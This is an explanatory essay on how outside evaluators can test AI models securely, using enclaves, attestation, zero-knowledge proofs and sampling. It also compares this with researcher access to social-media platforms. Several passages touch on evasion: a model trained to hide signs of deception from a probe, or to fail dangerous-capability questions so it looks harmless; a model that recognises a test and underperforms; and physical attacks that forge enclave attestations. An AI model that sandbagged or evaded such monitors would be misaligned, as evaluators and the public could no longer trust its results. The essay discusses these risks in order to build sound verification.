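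Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied that outside bodies could make the decisions, for instance a central platform that hosts many companies' models and sets common rules. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends an independent mediator, and Bucknall and Trager suggest a board separate from the developer's own research. These proposals could make refusals fairer, but the mediator would need the technical skill to judge what a result might leak, and most people with that skill work for the companies.

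The developer also learns how the evaluator works. In the British pilot, Anthropic could not see the biology questions but could read the code that fed them to the model. This hardly matters for a simple quiz, but the deception probe's whole method is its code and example lies. A developer that kept them could train its next model until the probe no longer flagged it, and might end up with a model that hides the signs of deception instead of an honest one. OpenMined is developing a way for evaluators to keep their code secret. The developer could then no longer review the code and would have to rely instead on strict limits on the size and form of the output, which would suit a pass rate better than an exploratory study of activations.

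Finally, an evaluator cannot see which model answered her, so, like the examiners in Banbury, she cannot be sure she tested the model customers use. Beers and Toner list protection against a deliberate swap among OpenMined's future plans. An honest developer can also cause this mismatch by accident. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version.

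After release, the evaluator can partly check that the research interface runs the same model as the public product by sending both the same prompts and comparing the output probabilities. These should match almost exactly if the weights, system prompt and settings are the same. The check works only if the public product provides probabilities, and a mismatch may just mean that the developer has updated the product. Before release there is no public version to compare, so she has to trust the developer about which model she is testing, unless the hardware can prove which model it ran.

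## Running the evaluation inside secure hardware

A secure enclave, a protected area that the computer's operator should not be able to read, can supply that proof. Its chip can issue an attestation, a signed report of which code the enclave is running. A developer can load its weights into the enclave and an evaluator her questions, and the test runs without either seeing the other's secret. They don't have to trust each other if both trust the chip and the program inside.

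*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes both balances, reports which is larger and erases everything else. Before entering a balance, each would check that the enclave held exactly that program.

Evaluators need this protection as much as developers do. Questions sent through an ordinary interface reach the developer's servers as readable text, and Bucknall and colleagues find that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. Even an honest developer might accidentally include the questions in its training data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer could train a dangerous model to fail the questions so that it looks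 harmless.

### How an enclave keeps a secret

Computers routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but they normally have to decrypt it to work on it. While a model runs on an ordinary server, its weights sit unencrypted in memory, where an administrator can copy them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but cannot yet handle large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

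An enclave decrypts data only inside the processor. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who read the memory modules would therefore find only encrypted data. The processor also prevents all other programs on the machine, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory. Debugging tools, which engineers normally use to watch a program run, do not work inside the enclave.

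Attestation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign reports. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave loads its software, the chip computes a hash of each layer. A hash is a short string that identifies the software, because changing even one character produces a completely different string. The signed report lists these hashes.

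A hash is useless to someone who doesn't know which software it belongs to. An evaluator can find out by compiling the published source code, hashing the result and comparing the two hashes. This works only if compiling the same source always produces an identical file, and the examiners of Huawei's code in Banbury had no assurance that it did.

The owner of secret data keeps it encrypted and gives the key only to an enclave whose report lists the expected hashes. A key-management service can apply this rule automatically, or the enclave can generate its own key pair and include the public key in its report.

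Large models run mostly on AI accelerators such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover the accelerator and the connection between the two. Nvidia's H100 has its own enclave features and can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in its private memory and encrypt the output before sending it back. In the simplest design, only the accelerator holds the key, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. More often, the main processor also runs an enclave, where it decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, engineers can also extend the main processor's enclave to include an accelerator without such features.

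### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Suppose an evaluator has written 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens, and a developer has an unreleased model. They first agree on a program that loads the model, runs it on each question, compares the answers with the key, and outputs the number of correct answers. Each side can try out the program using a tiny public model and harmless questions as stand-ins.

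The developer may not want to show the evaluator the code that runs its model, because the code reveals the architecture. Trask and colleagues observe that this code consists largely of calls to public software libraries, for operations such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The secret is how the developer arranges these calls. The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of her scoring method in the same way.

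Both sides then compile the agreed program and compare hashes. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other advantage. Each side sends the enclave a random number, which the attestation must include so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. Each then checks the chip's signature, the random number and the hashes for itself.

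If everything matches, the developer encrypts its weights with its own key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key from the report, and sends both to the enclave. Only the enclave holds the private key needed to decrypt them. The evaluator sends her questions and scoring code the same way. Inside the enclave, the program runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops either side's code from tampering with the signing process.

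Egress control comes from the program itself. It may output one number and nothing else, since even an error message could quote a question. Suppose the model answers 236 of the 400 questions correctly. The enclave produces a final report:

*report* = Sign(chip's private key; hash of the enclave software, hash of the weights, hash of the questions and scoring code, 236)

After the evaluation, the secure environment shuts down, which destroys the key that encrypts its memory. The evaluator can publish the report without revealing any of the questions. If she tests another model next year, a matching hash of the question set will show that she used the same questions.

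Customers can also use the attestation report to check that they are getting the tested model. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave, customers' software can compare its weight hash with the one in the report. This would prevent the developer from giving the evaluator one model and the public another, but only if the developer is willing to serve the model this way and the hashes cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. Every update would also produce a new hash and require a new test.

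### From test scores to activations

The example largely follows the protocol that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed at Cambridge University and described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which offered no accelerator, and ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with published weights. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they quantised it, storing each weight with fewer digits. Their protocol also performs this step inside an enclave and produces a signed report linking the compressed model's hash to the original's.

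Schnabl and colleagues sent the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while a GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202. At the enclave's speed, 500 answers of 400 tokens each would take about 30 hours. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches its listed prices for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running without an accelerator, and they expect a version on enclave-capable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

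An evaluator who wants to study activations needs more than a single score. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a design built around an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of operations that give evaluators analytical signals from inside the model without revealing the raw parameters. The results leave through a governed egress pipeline, which limits how much anyone could extract. In the deception test from the previous section, the evaluator would train her probe through this interface, and the pipeline would determine whether she received only the error rates or the flagged answers too.

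The design has three versions that place trust in different parties, in the hope that more developers will find one acceptable. According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the instrumentation layer. Evaluators need that layer most, so the design is still some way from being a working service.

In the one similar trial so far, Alejandro Tlaie of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, worked with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, to examine GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The model has published weights and about 744 billion parameters. The tests used vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations as the model runs. Tinfoil's account, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), reports that the enclave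 slowed GLM-5.1 by about 33% with the tool attached, compared with 6.7% in ordinary use.

Tinfoil's explanation for the slowdown is plausible. Normally the GPU records the sequence of operations for one token and replays it on a single instruction. The interpretability tool has to interrupt between layers, so the processor must issue the instructions one by one, and the enclave encrypts each exchange. In Tinfoil's full timings for a second model, a job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 with the tool, and 2.168 with both the tool and the enclave. Most of the delay came from the tool, so an evaluator would face much of it on an unprotected machine too. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and an evaluator should have someone else repeat the measurements.

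Developers also have their own reasons to build enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper covers serving customers and leaves interpretability research out of scope. Its three parties are the model owner, the data owner and the company that runs the computers. An evaluator with secret questions could take the data owner's place with few changes. The paper also suggests that a developer might keep a dangerous model's weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even its own staff could not read them directly. A developer that did this to prevent theft would already have much of what it needs for confidential testing.

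### Enclaves and proprietary models

Until 2026, publicly described enclave tests used models that anyone could download. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK institute did not meet the main goal, because neither side had any secrets to protect.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights are secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares hiding the test prompts to keeping an exam paper from students until the exam. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, used prompts that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had held in reserve and never shown to any model. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.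 Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's software handled code submission and approval. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the replies and had its staff judge them, so it received the replies themselves, not just a score. Google could not see the prompts or replies, and AVERI could not see the weights.

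Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google or OpenMined, acknowledge the gaps. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only public library functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The general argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break them, but in these tests the cloud provider was Google, the company from which the enclave had to hide the questions.

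The arrangement still protects well against accidents, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Accidents are probably the more likely way for test questions to reach a training set. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong evidence of such contamination in about half of 31 models. Their paper reports no scores, so readers learn that the procedure can work but not how safely Gemini behaved. Its figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot.

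| Test | Model | Hardware | Secrets at stake | What the evaluator received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | GPU enclave | None | Answers to biology questions |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Processor enclave, no GPU | None | Scores on three tests |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Eight H200 GPUs | None | Activations |
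| AVERI and Singapore's institute with Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One H100 | Weights and prompts | Replies |

Flash Lite was the cheapest model in its generation and fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, though Google calls it "frontier class". Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs, and the enclave would have to protect every link between them. Tinfoil's trial suggests that a group of eight GPUs is manageable, and Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines. No published test has combined a proprietary model with access to its activations inside an enclave.

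Progress has still been fairly quick. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that secure evaluations in enclaves would be feasible in one to four years, and Google's single-GPU version came 14 months later. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers and evaluators have put in place.

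### Attacks through the memory slot

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the chips that enclaves depend on. All three use a small device, placed between a server's memory module and its motherboard, to intercept the encrypted data passing through.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, shows that encrypted memory can still leak information. The encryption on these chips is deterministic, so the same value written to the same place in memory always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker who knows what the software is likely to write can gradually build a dictionary that translates encrypted values into real ones.

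Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits the assumption that memory returns what the processor stored there. It uses a device that secretly redirects the processor's requests to another memory location, which lets an attacker read or replace protected data. KU Leuven puts the device's cost at less than 50 euros.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by the WireTap group, extends the method to DDR5 and so to the newest enclaves from Intel and AMD. It can extract the keys that sign attestations, so a valid report no longer proves that it came from a genuine enclave. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the processor's enclave, so it fails too. According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers with stolen keys could run AI workloads with no enclave protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*,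 notes that the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system, but the whole attack takes about three minutes.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave a similar answer, according to SecurityWeek. Both companies accept that the attacks work but do not promise to protect against them. This position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre, where few strangers could reach the memory slots. It is less reassuring in an AI evaluation, because the developer may run the data centre and so control both the building and the operating system.

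In the pathogen test, a developer that had extracted a signing key could forge an attestation containing the right hashes and its own public key. The evaluator's checks would succeed, so she would send her questions to the developer, which could then sign any score. If the evaluator owned the machine, she could steal the weights the same way. Losing the weights would be much worse, because the evaluator can write new questions but the developer cannot take back a stolen model. This favours keeping the machine with the developer or with a company that neither party controls.

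Physical security has to make up for what the chips do not guarantee, whoever hosts the machine. An independent inspector could check the server, seal it and record its chip's certificate. The evaluator could then reject reports from any other chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes it harder to pass off a forged result, but it also increases the risk of a leak, since one broken enclave could expose the weights or the questions. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for enclaves protected against physical attack. The protection Intel and AMD claim for their chips falls short of that. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid relying on the chip but would require much more computation.

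### A genuine result from a poor test

Attestation shows which code ran on which data, but not whether the test was any good. For example, in the Cambridge prototype, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test, but the scoring program counted every answer it could not interpret as wrong. Excluding those answers, the score was 57.4%. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the same test, while Llama's developers reported 66.7% after showing the model five worked examples with each question. An enclave would have produced a valid signature for any of these scores.

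The same applies to a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. An evaluator who can read the replies might notice something odd about the wrong answers, as AVERI's staff could have done with Gemini's, but one who receives only a signed score of 236 out of 400 cannot. To learn more, she would have to agree on a new program with the developer, compile and check it, and start another enclave.

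## Proving results with cryptography

A developer that extracted the signing key from its own chip could sign any score it liked. Cryptographic proofs avoid this weakness because they don't rely on a chip to keep a secret. The developer publishes a result together with a file that nobody could produce in any practical amount of time if the result were false. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer, without clearance, access to the developer's office or trust in a chip maker. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable*, a paper on such proofs for language models, that people can also repeat the check at any later time without having the weights.

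### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. Suppose Ann writes down a number from one to ten and wants to show later that she hasn't changed it. If she published the hash of the number alone, Ben could hash all ten numbers and see which one matches. She therefore adds a long random string to her number and publishes the hash of both together, so Ben can't work out the number. When she reveals the number and the string, he hashes them himself and checks that the result matches the published hash. She can't substitute another number, because finding a different input with the same hash would take far too long on any computer.

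A developer can commit to its weights in the same way, except that it never wants to reveal them. A zero-knowledge proof lets it prove facts about the committed weights while keeping them hidden. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects that they are the same colour. He takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the colours were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

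Random challenges can also check arithmetic. A language model does most of its work by multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If the developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a column of random numbers, *r*, and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps and this test takes about 300 million. Proofs for language models use more elaborate versions of this test, and in zero-knowledge proofs the checker sees only commitments and disguised values. The developer computes the challenges by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't choose convenient ones. The result is a single file that anyone can check.

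### From weights to a published score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out how to use these proofs in evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without exchanging messages with its maker. The developer first turns its model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the arithmetic was correct. The equations use whole numbers and have no division, so 17 ÷ 5 becomes 17 = 5 × 3 + 2, with a check that the remainder is smaller than 5. Software then generates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else, and the developer publishes a hash of its weights.

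Next the developer and the evaluator agree on a test, such as the 400 questions about pathogens in the enclave example. The developer runs the model on each question and proves that weights with the published hash produced the answer. It can publish all the answers and proofs, so that anyone can check them and count the correct answers. But a rival could train a copy of the model on the answers, and outsiders could study them for information the developer would rather not disclose, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people, though an evaluator might welcome that. The developer can instead publish another proof that checks all 400 and reveals only the total, 236. This takes more computing, and someone has to review the code that does the counting.

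The developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so this method protects an evaluator's secrets less well than an enclave does. The evaluator can withhold the questions until the developer has published its commitment, which stops the developer from training the tested model on them, though it could still train its next model on them.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to training data. The developer commits to its dataset as well as its weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Anyone can then propose a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof. In one trial, checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for copies of a rights holder's work cost $108. In principle, an evaluator could use this method to learn, without reading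 the data, whether a developer had removed dangerous biology texts.

Proving a whole training run for a large language model is still far off. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the calculations it covers takes 130.6 seconds for one 512-token passage and a 13-billion-parameter model. A trillion tokens of training data would contain about two billion such passages.

### What a valid proof establishes

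In the pathogen example, the proof establishes that the developer has weights with the published hash, and that running the agreed program with those weights on those 400 questions gives a score of 236. The proof is exact and very hard to fake, but it covers only these two facts.

A proof of a model's test scores doesn't establish that customers use the same model. South and colleagues call this the Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during tests. A developer could tune a model for safety in a way that lowers its performance, publish proven safety scores, and then sell the untuned version. To catch this, a customer could demand a proof that an ordinary answer came from weights with the same hash as the tested model's. Even that proof shows only that the tested model can produce the answer, and the developer might have produced it some other way. This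 alternative becomes less plausible as more varied answers pass the check.

A proof does not make the test worth running, and neither does an enclave's signature. The proof also does not cover the filters and tools around the model unless the agreed program includes them.

Verifiers must still place some trust in the software and its setup. The proofs of South and colleagues and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues depend on public parameters made from random numbers, and anyone who kept all of those numbers could forge proofs. More than 75 people helped create the parameters, which are safe if even one of them destroyed their contribution. Newer systems built on hashes avoid this step. Software errors are harder to rule out. For FlashProve, a proof system that Anthropic released in November 2026, the team verified the protocol's security with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According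 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), there is no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### From thirteen days to an hour

In 2024, the largest language model for which South and colleagues produced a proof had 250,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial model. One proof covered one token, took 2,781 seconds and used a 219-gigabyte proving key. At that speed, 400 one-token answers would take almost 13 days.

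Later systems handle much larger models.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 seconds | – |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | One training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | – |
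| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches | Different top-ranked token at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Different top-ranked token at 13.7% of positions |

*DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, assuming a separate proof for every token. Sable needs only one proof for the whole reply. It passes the finished text through the model once and checks at each position that the model would have chosen the next token.

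FlashProve could prove the 400 one-token answers in about an hour, for a model more than a million times larger than nanoGPT. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for about 16 million requests. VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model, compared with FlashProve's 110, but has not published its code.

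Proving a run still takes far more computation than the run itself. Anthropic measured 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as his own software needs to run the same model, and about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style setup. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, a 4,096-token run costs about 0.13 cents and its proof 6.4 cents. Proving 10,000 such runs would therefore cost about $640, which is small for a safety evaluation. Proving every customer reply would require dozens of times as many GPUs as the service itself. By contrast, an enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use in Tinfoil's trial.

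Neither of the fastest public systems is ready for use with a secret model on long tasks. FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the architecture, handles at most 1,024 tokens, and works only with models that use only part of their network for each token. Sable can prove 16,384 tokens but ran out of GPU memory at about 32,000, and it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that someone could reconstruct the weights from about 20,000 of its proofs, so he recommends it only for models with published weights. An AI agent that works for hours can produce far more text than either system can prove at once.

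### The model that gets proved

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Ordinary inference doesn't always give the same answer, because GPUs round their results, and the rounding can change with the order of additions or the number of requests processed together. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

The replacement is less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has 8.3% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two newer Qwen models, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. These losses may be acceptable for a product, but an evaluator who cares about a rare dangerous answer can't assume that the original and the replacement produce it equally often.

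Small differences also accumulate over a reply. If FlashProve's version picks a different token at 7% of positions, and the differences are independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched completely in the FlashProve team's test. An honest developer that served the ordinary version would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve has a looser check that tolerates some departures from the top-ranked token, but this gives a dishonest developer some room to alter replies.

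Developers could avoid the problem by selling the whole-number version. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove ordinary inference instead, by checking that each operation stayed within its permitted rounding error. The full proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the method keeps the weights secret is unfinished. If others confirm that the method works on larger models, it would remove one of the main objections to these proofs.

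### Computing on encrypted data

An evaluator who wants to hide her questions from the developer could use homomorphic encryption, which would let the developer run the model on encrypted text by adding and multiplying encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the evaluator can read the result. But each encrypted number takes up far more memory than the original, and every multiplication adds random noise that would eventually make the result unreadable, so the computer must repeatedly run a slow procedure to reduce the noise. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Operations such as turning scores into probabilities are even harder, because the encryption supports only addition and multiplication.

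Multi-party computation divides the secret instead. Suppose two parties count from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. To share the number 7, one receives 62 and the other 45, which add up to 107, or 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange data to multiply them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the method's overhead to this communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimate that training an eight-layer image model with protection against cheating participants would generate up to 5 petabytes of traffic, with $450,000 in network charges. South and colleagues note that neither form of encrypted computation gives the public a proof that the run was correct.

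### Fixed tests and open questions

Proofs work best when both sides know the question beforehand, but an evaluator who is exploring chooses each question after seeing the last answer. To prove each step, the developer would have to turn each new program into a circuit and run a computation that takes dozens of times more compute than the original. The evaluator would then discard most of the proven results.

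Proponents suggest exploring first and proving later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". The developer returns each result at normal speed and saves what it needs to make the proof. When the evaluator has finished, she asks for proofs of the few findings that matter and of a random sample of the rest. Suppose she has 10,000 saved replies and the developer secretly used a safer model for 5% of them. The chance that a random sample of *n* replies includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.95^*n*, so asking for 60 proofs would expose the swap 95% of the time. At Sable's price, the 60 proofs would cost about $4.

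This answers the objection about cost well, provided that the developer runs the whole-number model throughout and commits to every reply before it learns which ones the evaluator will challenge. Sampling is much weaker against a developer that cheats rarely. If the developer replaced only the one reply that revealed a dangerous ability, 60 challenges would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. The evaluator can improve those odds by also challenging any reply that looks suspicious.

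Some checks need even less computation but give up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to every intermediate value of a run and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But each check reveals some of the developer's weights and may miss errors outside that path.

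*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, sampling for large volumes of traffic, and enclaves where people are willing to trust the hardware. With any of these methods, the developer still has to agree to run the program. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may refuse a question whose answer would reveal too much, such as a request to print the training data. Some of the most useful questions, such as why an engineer ignored an alarm, can't be written as programs.

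## Researcher access to online platforms: permission, then legal right

An AI developer can usually end an evaluator's visit or refuse to run the evaluator's program. For years, academics who study social media also depended on companies' permission. Facebook and its rivals held the records that would show how a false story spread or what an algorithm recommended to teenagers, and outsiders saw only what the companies chose to release. In 2022 the European Union gave researchers a legal right to some of those records, so platforms can be used to compare access by permission with access by law.

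### Social Science One and the missing users

In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. This gave Facebook a strong reason to share less data with academics, but it was also under pressure to allow independent study of its effect on elections. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One to address both concerns.

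Their plan separated the people who knew the company's secrets from the people who published. A few senior academics would sign nondisclosure agreements, learn what data Facebook held and choose datasets worth releasing. In exchange for this access, they would give up the right to publish what they had seen. Other researchers would receive the chosen datasets and publish without needing Facebook's approval.

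The first large dataset, which covered links shared on Facebook, took almost two years to arrive, while lawyers and engineers argued about privacy and the foundations paying for the research threatened to withdraw. The version released in February 2020 described about 38 million links, with counts of how many people of each country, age group and sex had seen, clicked or shared each one. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out whether a particular person had clicked a particular link.

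Suppose 12 Italian women aged 25 to 34 clicked on a link, and the noise typically moves a count by about 40 in either direction. The published figure might be 47 or −23, which is useless by itself. Across 10,000 such links, the true total is 120,000, and the errors partly cancel out, so the total is typically off by about 40 × √10,000 = 4,000, or roughly 3%. Researchers could therefore study broad patterns but not the first hours of a single rumour.

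Researchers knew about the noise and could allow for it, but they did not know that an error had left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not infer. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset disagreed with a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content. By then, researchers had used the data for a year and a half. People without a detectable leaning probably read less political news, so some studies may have overstated how much of it the average American saw.

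A secure enclave would not have detected this mistake, because it would have protected and signed the incomplete file just as it would a complete one. Giglietto caught it by comparing the file with a second source, which he had only because Facebook happened to publish it.

### Independence by permission

Facebook's parent company, Meta, went much further for the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who assembled a team of 17 academics to work with Meta's own researchers. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, they agreed at the start that the academics would publish whatever they found without interference. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the company did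 not pay the academics. Meta's staff handled the raw data for privacy reasons.

The partnership allowed experiments that no outsider could have run alone. The team gave some consenting participants chronological feeds instead of ranked ones, hid reshared posts from others, and showed a third group less from sources that shared their politics. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from New York University's social media research centre, reports that these changes strongly affected what people saw but did not sway their political attitudes. For a later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, the team randomly removed political ads from some feeds for six weeks before the election. The experiment included 25,925 Instagram users, and the team found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or political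 knowledge.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the whole project as an independent outsider. In his published verdict, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it was not a model for future collaborations. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that he nonetheless found Meta had mostly kept its promises.

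Meta's influence over the order of work troubled Wagner. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and pushed to finish those papers first, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. Wagner suggested this could be read as an attempt to reassure regulators with the first headlines. When the papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Several of the academics disagreed with him, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Even if a company keeps a promise not to edit the papers, it can still shape what the public hears by deciding which come out first.

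In 2024, a group led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out a further weakness. While the experiment on feed order was running, Facebook had made emergency changes to its feed after the November 2020 vote to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. The experiment's comparison group therefore saw an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, with less misinformation than the ordinary one would have shown. Meta had announced some of these measures, and the critics did not show that the measured effects were wrong for those weeks. But readers who took the results as a description of Facebook in normal times may have drawn the wrong conclusion. An AI evaluator faces the same problem when testing a model while the developer has temporarily tightened its filters.

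### When the company changes its mind

CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts were attracting the most attention. In 2020 a *New York Times* reporter used it to publish daily lists of the best-performing links, and conservative commentators often dominated them. Some Facebook executives disliked the lists and argued that engagement was a poor measure of what most people saw. Meta broke up the team behind the tool in 2021 and closed it in mid-August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

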